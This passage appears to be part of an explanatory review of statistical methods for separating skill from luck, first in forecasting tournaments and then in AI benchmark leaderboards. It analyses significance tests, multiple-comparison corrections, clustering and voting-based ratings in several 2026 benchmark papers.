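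The investors' ranking therefore gives no evidence of skill, but one year is too short to rule skill out. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. A test with 80% power would need about eight years of data to distinguish a team with a true ratio of 1, which is very good, from one with a ratio of zero. Staněk also found that a team with no ability to earn higher returns could improve its chance of winning by adjusting its bets according to its current rank.

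### Skill that lasts from season to season

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015, got its evidence for skill by comparing the same people's scores in different seasons. Suppose each person's score is the sum of a lasting skill and luck that is independent from one season to the next. The covariance between two seasons' scores is then the variance of skill, because luck contributes nothing to it. Dividing this covariance by the variance of a season's scores gives the correlation between seasons, V_skill / (V_skill + V_luck), which is the fraction used earlier to correct a winner's score for luck. The calculation estimates how much of the variation in scores is skill, but doesn't test whether any one person is better than another. It also avoids the problem of correlated questions, because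 ten questions about one war may increase the effect of luck on a season's scores, but that luck doesn't carry over to the next season.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which summarises a book about the project, gives a correlation of 0.65 between years. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the three pairs of neighbouring seasons, with 209 to 511 forecasters per pair. So about two thirds of the variation in a season's scores appears to be lasting skill.

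That may be an overestimate. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they answered, so some of the correlation may come from people being consistently active. Their sample also includes only people who kept forecasting and explained their answers in writing. Luck can also last for more than one season, since someone who always bets on the status quo will do well twice if little changes in either year.

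AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the project's top performers, kept their status from one year to the next. But if scores were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 between years, only about 26–31% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Either superforecasters could keep their status without finishing in the top 2%, or something else helped them.

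Teamwork is one possible explanation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project put the top 2% of first-year forecasters together in elite teams, whose members shared more news and asked one another more questions. This could also explain why *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that superforecasters went two years in a row without regressing toward the mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.7, they should have lost about 30% of their lead over the average forecaster. Their later scores are good evidence that the whole programme worked, but they don't show how much of the advantage was individual skill.

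### Lasting skill and an uncertain order

Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves the order near the top very uncertain. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, the chance that the higher scorer of two forecasters is really the more skilled depends on the gap between them:

| Gap between two scores, in standard deviations | Where such a gap is typical | Chance that the higher scorer is more skilled |
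|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | First and second place among 500 | 63% |
| 1.0 | An average forecaster and one who beats 84% of the field | 86% |
| 2.5 | The top quarter and the bottom quarter | Over 99% |

After one season, an ordinary test at the 5% level could separate two forecasters only if their scores differed by about 1.5 standard deviations. It would easily separate most of the top quarter from most of the bottom quarter, but almost never first place from second. The correlation between one season's scores and the next would fall from 0.7 among all forecasters to about 0.3 among the first season's top 2%, because people in such a narrow group differ little in skill.

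This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. The tournament drew a varied pool of volunteers who answered many questions, so differences in skill were large compared with luck. Professional economists mostly use the same data and similar methods, so they differ less in skill, and the average member of the American survey made only 20 forecasts. The two groups of studies also tested different things, since a forecaster can be better than most rivals every year without ever beating the average of their forecasts.

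Poor forecasters may also be easier to recognise than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning in forecasters' written explanations, then sorted 1,770 season records into nine groups by the combined rating. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 across the bottom three groups but by only 0.08 across the top three. This fits the economists' survey, where the worst forecasters' results differed most clearly from luck.

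A large dataset can sometimes establish the order of the top methods. When every M5 series counted equally, the ranking of the top five was almost identical in both halves of the data. But few contests between people will ever have M5's 30,000 series, and more data cannot settle an order that keeps changing. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found systematic differences in accuracy among participants in the European Central Bank's survey, but some were relatively better in calm periods and others in volatile ones. Their ranking over ten years may therefore depend mainly on how many of those years were calm.

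## How often do rankings of AI models on benchmarks survive testing?

Several papers from 2026 tested whether models on a benchmark differed significantly, comparing either every pair or only the pairs near the top. After correction for the number of comparisons, between about a sixth and more than nine tenths of the pairs still differed significantly, depending on the paper.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects. The other papers tested benchmarks that their own authors had built. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks and scored each answer by the share of an expert's checklist it met, averaged over three runs. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*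 (Pall, 2026) asked 12 models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast programs written by 13 models ran, on 99 exercises from the website LeetCode and on ten heavier programs. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write unit tests, which are short programs that check other code, in 25 settings that combined five programming languages with five ways of supplying context.

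| Benchmark | Models | Pairs | Test | Correction | Clusters | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro sample | 6 | 15 | Paired z-test | Bonferroni or Holm | Ignored | 5 before correction, 3 after (20%) |
| APEX-Accounting | 9 | 36 | Paired t-test | Benjamini–Hochberg | Ignored | 34 after (94%) |
| Indian regulation | 12 | 66 | Paired bootstrap | Bonferroni | Ignored | 36 before, 15 or 16 after (23–24%) |
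| Indian regulation | 12 | 66 | Paired bootstrap | Bonferroni | Resampled by document | 29 before, 11 after (17%) |
| PerfArena speed, 99 exercises | 13 | 78 | Bootstrap of ratings | Holm | Resampled by exercise | 42 after (54%) |
| PerfArena speed, 10 programs | 13 | 78 | Bootstrap of ratings | Holm | Resampled by program | 21 after (27%) |
| XREPOTEST, leading models only | 14 | 90 over 25 settings | McNemar | Holm | Ignored | 56 after (62%) |

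An average of the last column would mean little, because the leaderboards in these papers are not a random sample. Mandujano Reyes deliberately picked models with similar scores. Rua and colleagues picked the LeetCode exercises on which fast and slow solutions differ most. The corrections also differ in strictness, and the XREPOTEST figure leaves out most of the models.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

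Mandujano Reyes extends the paired test to any number of models by splitting the score of model m on question i into four parts:

s_{i,m} = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_{i,m}.

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far model m is above or below it, δ_i is how easy question i is for all the models, and γ_{i,m} is whatever remains. The α_m are fixed unknown numbers, while the δ_i are random draws from a wider population of questions, which makes this a random-effects model.

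The null hypothesis is that all the α_m are zero, so the models are equally good. The test statistic, F, compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation that the leftover noise would produce. With n questions and K models,

F = [n × the sum of (model's average − overall average)² / (K − 1)] / [the sum of squared leftovers / ((n − 1)(K − 1))].

If the models are equally good, F should be close to 1.

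With two models, this is the paired t-test. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same question cancels δ_i and leaves the difference d_i. The top of the fraction becomes n × d̄²/2 and the bottom becomes s²/2, where s² is the variance of the differences. Their ratio is n × d̄²/s², which is t². In the running example, t was 1.5, so F is 2.25 and the p-value is 0.14 as before.

With more than two models, a significant F test shows that some differ but not which ones, so the analyst still needs pairwise tests with a correction. In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 questions, uncorrected pairwise tests found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%, and the F test alone gave a false positive in 5% of runs.

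For clustered questions, Mandujano Reyes adds a random effect u_c that all the questions in cluster c share. If u_c has variance τ², any two of a model's scores in the same cluster have covariance τ². For a single model's average score, this gives the same answer as a clustered standard error, provided that the covariance is the same for every such pair. His formula does not support his claim that the result carries over to the difference between two models, because every model gets the same u_c, which cancels from the score differences just as δ_i does. Score differences within a subject are still correlated if, for example, one model is relatively better at law and the other at physics. Capturing this correlation requires a separate random effect for each model in each subject.

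The formula is also easy to fit wrongly. Mandujano Reyes first included the subject effect but not the question effect, and the standard error of a difference was 1.57 percentage points, about what an unpaired test would give. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28.

### Which claims survive

The six models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The F test gave a p-value of 0.0005, so they are not all equally good. When Mandujano Reyes ignored that the models had answered the same questions, the p-value rose to 0.013.

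The random-effects model gives every pair the same standard error, so the p-values for individual pairs follow from the published averages. These are the five pairs that differ significantly before correction:

| Better model | Worse model | Gap (percentage points) | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | 0.00005 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.002 | 0.0036 |
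| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.6 | 0.006 | 0.0042 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |

Mandujano Reyes reports that three pairs remain significant after correction under the paired tests but only two under the random-effects model, where the third pair's p-value of 0.0034 is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. He takes this as a sign of how sensitive a borderline claim can be. But the third pair is significant under Holm's method, which gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, so the paired tests and the random-effects model agree when Holm's method is used.

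The only claims that survive are that the last-placed model is worse than the top two and that the fifth is worse than the first. There is no significant difference between any two adjacent models in the ranking, or between the first and the third or fourth.

Before correction, five pairs differed significantly whether the test was paired or unpaired. Pairing matters more after correction. Judging by the published standard errors of the separate scores, only the 5.3-point gap would remain significant in an unpaired test with a Bonferroni or Holm correction.

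None of these tests allows for correlation between score differences on questions in the same subject. The subjects average 107 questions each, so a correlation of only 0.01 would double the variance, and no pair of models would then differ significantly after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. A claim that one model is better on academic questions in general requires an adjustment for this correlation, but a claim about MMLU-Pro itself does not, because Mandujano Reyes sampled all 14 of its subjects in proportion to their size.

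### Why the smallest set of questions separated the most models

Nearly all pairs of models differ significantly on APEX-Accounting, even though it has only 160 tasks, about a tenth as many as the MMLU-Pro sample. This is mainly because the models' scores are much further apart. Benchek and colleagues report scores from 24.4% to 56.4%, a range of 32 points, compared with 5.3 points in the MMLU-Pro sample.

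A rough calculation shows how much the range explains. Suppose the models' scores are evenly spaced from top to bottom, and every pair has the same standard error. The number of pairs that survive Bonferroni then depends only on how many ranks apart two models must be for their gap to pass the threshold:

| Benchmark | Questions | Range of scores (points) | Standard error of a difference (points) | Ranks apart needed | Surviving pairs predicted | Surviving pairs observed |
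|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Accounting | 160 | 32.0 | About 1.9 | 2 | 28 of 36 | At least 27 |
| Indian regulation | 406 | 14.5 | About 2.4 | 7 | 15 of 66 | 15 or 16 |
| MMLU-Pro sample | 1,497 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 4 | 3 of 15 | 3 |

Such a crude calculation would not usually agree this closely, but the agreement suggests that the range of scores, measured in standard errors, explains most of the differences between these three benchmarks. The APEX-Accounting figure of 27 is lower than the 34 in the first table because Bonferroni is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg method that Benchek and colleagues used. They report adjusted p-values below 0.001 for 27 pairs. The unadjusted values for those pairs are therefore below 0.00075, which is under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014.

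APEX-Accounting also gets more information from each task. Its standard errors imply that the difference between two models' scores on a task has a standard deviation of about 24 points, compared with about 48 or 49 points for the right-or-wrong questions in the other two benchmarks. Halving the standard deviation improves precision as much as asking four times as many questions. Partial credit and averaging over three runs both help, because two models that each complete most of a task get similar scores instead of one passing and the other failing.

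More questions would still help on MMLU-Pro. The full benchmark has 12,032 questions, and the predictions Mandujano Reyes used are available for all of them. If the averages stayed the same, the standard error of a difference would fall to about 0.45 points, and 12 of the 15 pairs would still differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction, instead of three.

Pall points out that some questions contribute nothing to a ranking. All 12 models got 143 of his 406 questions right and another five wrong. A question that k models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs of models, which is 36 for an even split and zero for a unanimous result. A third of the questions account for 69% of the disagreements between models. Pall concludes, correctly, that a gap of a few points rests on less evidence than the number of questions suggests, but a paired test already takes this into account.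 Dropping the 148 unanimous questions would multiply every gap and every standard error by about 1.57, so the test statistics would hardly change. The unanimous questions do waste the effort of writing them.

Neighbours in a ranking are the hardest to separate. In APEX-Accounting, all 28 pairs of models at least two ranks apart differ significantly, but only six of the eight neighbouring pairs do. The other two are Muse-Spark-1.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.2 points apart, and GLM-5.2 and Grok-4.5, 1.9 points apart. Neighbours' scores are closer together on longer leaderboards, and Yang and Chen could separate almost no neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most positions in a ranking can therefore be uncertain even when most pairs of models differ significantly.

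### What clustering removes

Pall's questions come from 34 regulatory documents. Some questions compare two documents, so he merged linked documents into 27 groups and resampled whole groups. Before correction, the number of significant pairs fell from 36 to 29, with eight pairs losing significance and one gaining it. After Bonferroni correction, the number fell from 15 or 16 to 11. The starting count is 15 or 16 because one pair's p-value is so close to the threshold that the result depends on the random numbers used in the bootstrap.

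Rua and colleagues asked for each program in seven languages, which gives up to seven comparisons per program for every pair of models. These comparisons aren't independent, because a model that finds a good algorithm in Python usually finds it in Java too. On the ten heavier programs, resampling each combination of program and language separately would have given significant speed differences for 33 of the 78 pairs, while resampling whole programs gave 21. With only ten programs to resample, even the p-values from the second method are uncertain.

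Ten programs are also too few to rule out some weak models as leaders. gpt-5.4-mini produced correct code for only 24 of the 70 combinations, and based on the fitted ratings, its code has an average 31% chance of being faster than another model's. It still counts as a tied leader for speed because no model is significantly better. Speed comparisons include only correct programs, so frequent failures widen a model's error bars but do not lower its rating.

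The tasks in APEX-Accounting come from ten invented companies, and the 16 tasks for each company share many files. Benchek and colleagues treat the tasks as independent. If score differences within a company had a correlation of 0.05, the standard errors would be 32% larger. Most of the 34 significant differences would still be significant, but three gaps between models next to each other in the ranking are only just significant with the reported standard errors. One of these is the gap between first and second place, where Claude Fable 5 leads Muse-Spark-1.1 by 3.8 points.

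### First place in 25 settings

In XREPOTEST, Le Quang and colleagues compare the top two models in 25 settings. By the stricter of their two criteria, the models differ only if their 95% intervals do not overlap, which happens in 10 settings. They write that these clear wins are mainly in PHP, Julia and Go, but by their published intervals, five are in PHP, three in Julia, two in Ruby and none in Go.

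McNemar's test, which compares the models function by function, finds a significant difference between the top two in at least 12 settings. That count leaves out three Ruby settings in which the runner-up's wide confidence intervals suggest that it was scored on only about half the functions. In two of the 12 settings, both in Rust, the top two models' intervals overlap. For example, when the models could see the whole file, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's tests passed for 21.2% of functions (interval 18.6–23.8%) and GPT-5.2's for 17.9% (15.5–20.4%), and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0013.

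The count of 56 significant pairs out of 90 is probably a little too high. Le Quang and colleagues say they corrected their p-values with Holm's method, but the published values match the uncorrected ones calculated from the test statistics. Applying Holm's method to all 90 pairs would remove at least four of the 56. The tests also treat the functions in each language as independent, although they come from only six to ten software projects.

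Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest pass rate in 16 of the 25 settings, not 21 as Le Quang and colleagues state. It leads in all five settings for Rust, Julia and PHP, and GPT-5.2 leads in all five for Go. Claude's 16 first places are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the five settings for each language use the same functions. If the Julia functions happened to suit one model, that model could benefit in all five Julia settings.

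### Leaderboards built on votes

Some leaderboards have no right answers to count. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π. The chance that A beats B is

π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The fitting procedure finds strengths at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. PerfArena uses the same method, but decides each duel by measuring which program is faster instead of by a person's judgment. A difference smaller than the measurement noise counts as half a win for each side.

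Arena displays models' strengths on chess's Elo scale, where a 10-point lead means a 51.4% chance of winning a duel. Detecting that lead with 80% power would take about 9,500 votes if only direct duels between the two models counted. Duels with other models also provide information, but detecting a lead of a few points still takes a great many votes.

When the top two models are close, reversing a few votes can change which one ranks first. Suppose models A and B have each been in 10,000 head-to-head comparisons, and every pair of models has been compared equally often. The fitted ranking then follows the number of wins. If A has 5,510 wins and B has 5,500, reversing six of the votes A won against B puts B first. The gap between their totals has a standard error of about 70 wins, so A's 10-win lead was already weak evidence that A is better.

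Even a significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If two models have 10,000 duels each, one needs about 138 more wins than the other for its lead to be significant. Reversing 70 votes between them, 0.7% of each model's duels, would erase that lead. With a million duels each, a significant lead is about 1,380 wins, and the share that would erase it falls to 0.07%. More votes reduce the effect of luck but not of bias. A few hundred supporters of one company, or a small general preference for longer answers, could produce a lead that is significant on any test.

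Intervals based on resampling single votes also don't account for correlation between votes from the same visitor, who may vote many times and have consistent tastes. If each visitor cast ten votes on a pair of models and those votes had a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error would be 38% larger than the calculated one. Resampling visitors, with each visitor's votes kept together, would correct this, as resampling whole programs does in PerfArena. The intervals also leave out the advantage a developer gains by privately testing many variants and releasing the best.

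Which model is better can depend on the task, but giving each model a single strength assumes that it doesn't. On PerfArena's LeetCode exercises, the speed rankings for two programming languages order 75% of model pairs the same way, on average. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 86%. GPT-6 Astra ranks first in five of the seven languages, but Claude Opus 5.5 beats it in PHP and Python. An overall ranking therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind it includes. PerfArena's organisers fix that mix in advance, while on Arena it depends on what visitors ask.

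### Significant differences that a new scoring rule reverses

Pall scored the same answers in two ways. The first compared their wording and numbers with a reference answer. The second used a small language model to grade them, except on yes-or-no questions, which kept their original scores. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with 12 models.

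Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.1% when graded against the reference answers, a gap easily large enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. When a language model judged the answers instead, Flash again scored 89.7% but Pro scored 94.8%, which moved Pro from tenth place to first and Flash from first to ninth. The significance test was not wrong, because it showed only that Flash's answers matched the references more often. The language model's verdicts are not a better standard of truth either, since Pall agreed with them on only 43% of the 174 answers where this judge and another language model disagreed.

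Technical settings can matter almost as much. Pall reran 11 of the models with the same limit on answer length, and also had to switch providers for some of them. Ten models' scores changed by up to 4.2 points, and the eleventh's changed by 10.6. On this benchmark, a gap of about 4.7 points is typically statistically significant before correction.

In APEX-Accounting, the order of the top two models also depends on which score is used. Claude Fable 5 met more of the checklist on average, but Muse-Spark-1.1 completed 21.5% of tasks perfectly at least once in eight attempts, against 20.1% for Claude. The choice of tasks may also affect the ranking. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for three models, two of which are on the leaderboard. Those two may score lower than they would on unselected tasks, and no test on the 160 chosen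 tasks can measure by how much.

Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review suspicious items in a benchmark on word meanings. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. The best models score about 95% on the corrected version, so a fair share of their apparent mistakes under the old answers could have been correct. A paired test treats the reference answers as correct, so when one is wrong, the test counts a point against a model that was right.
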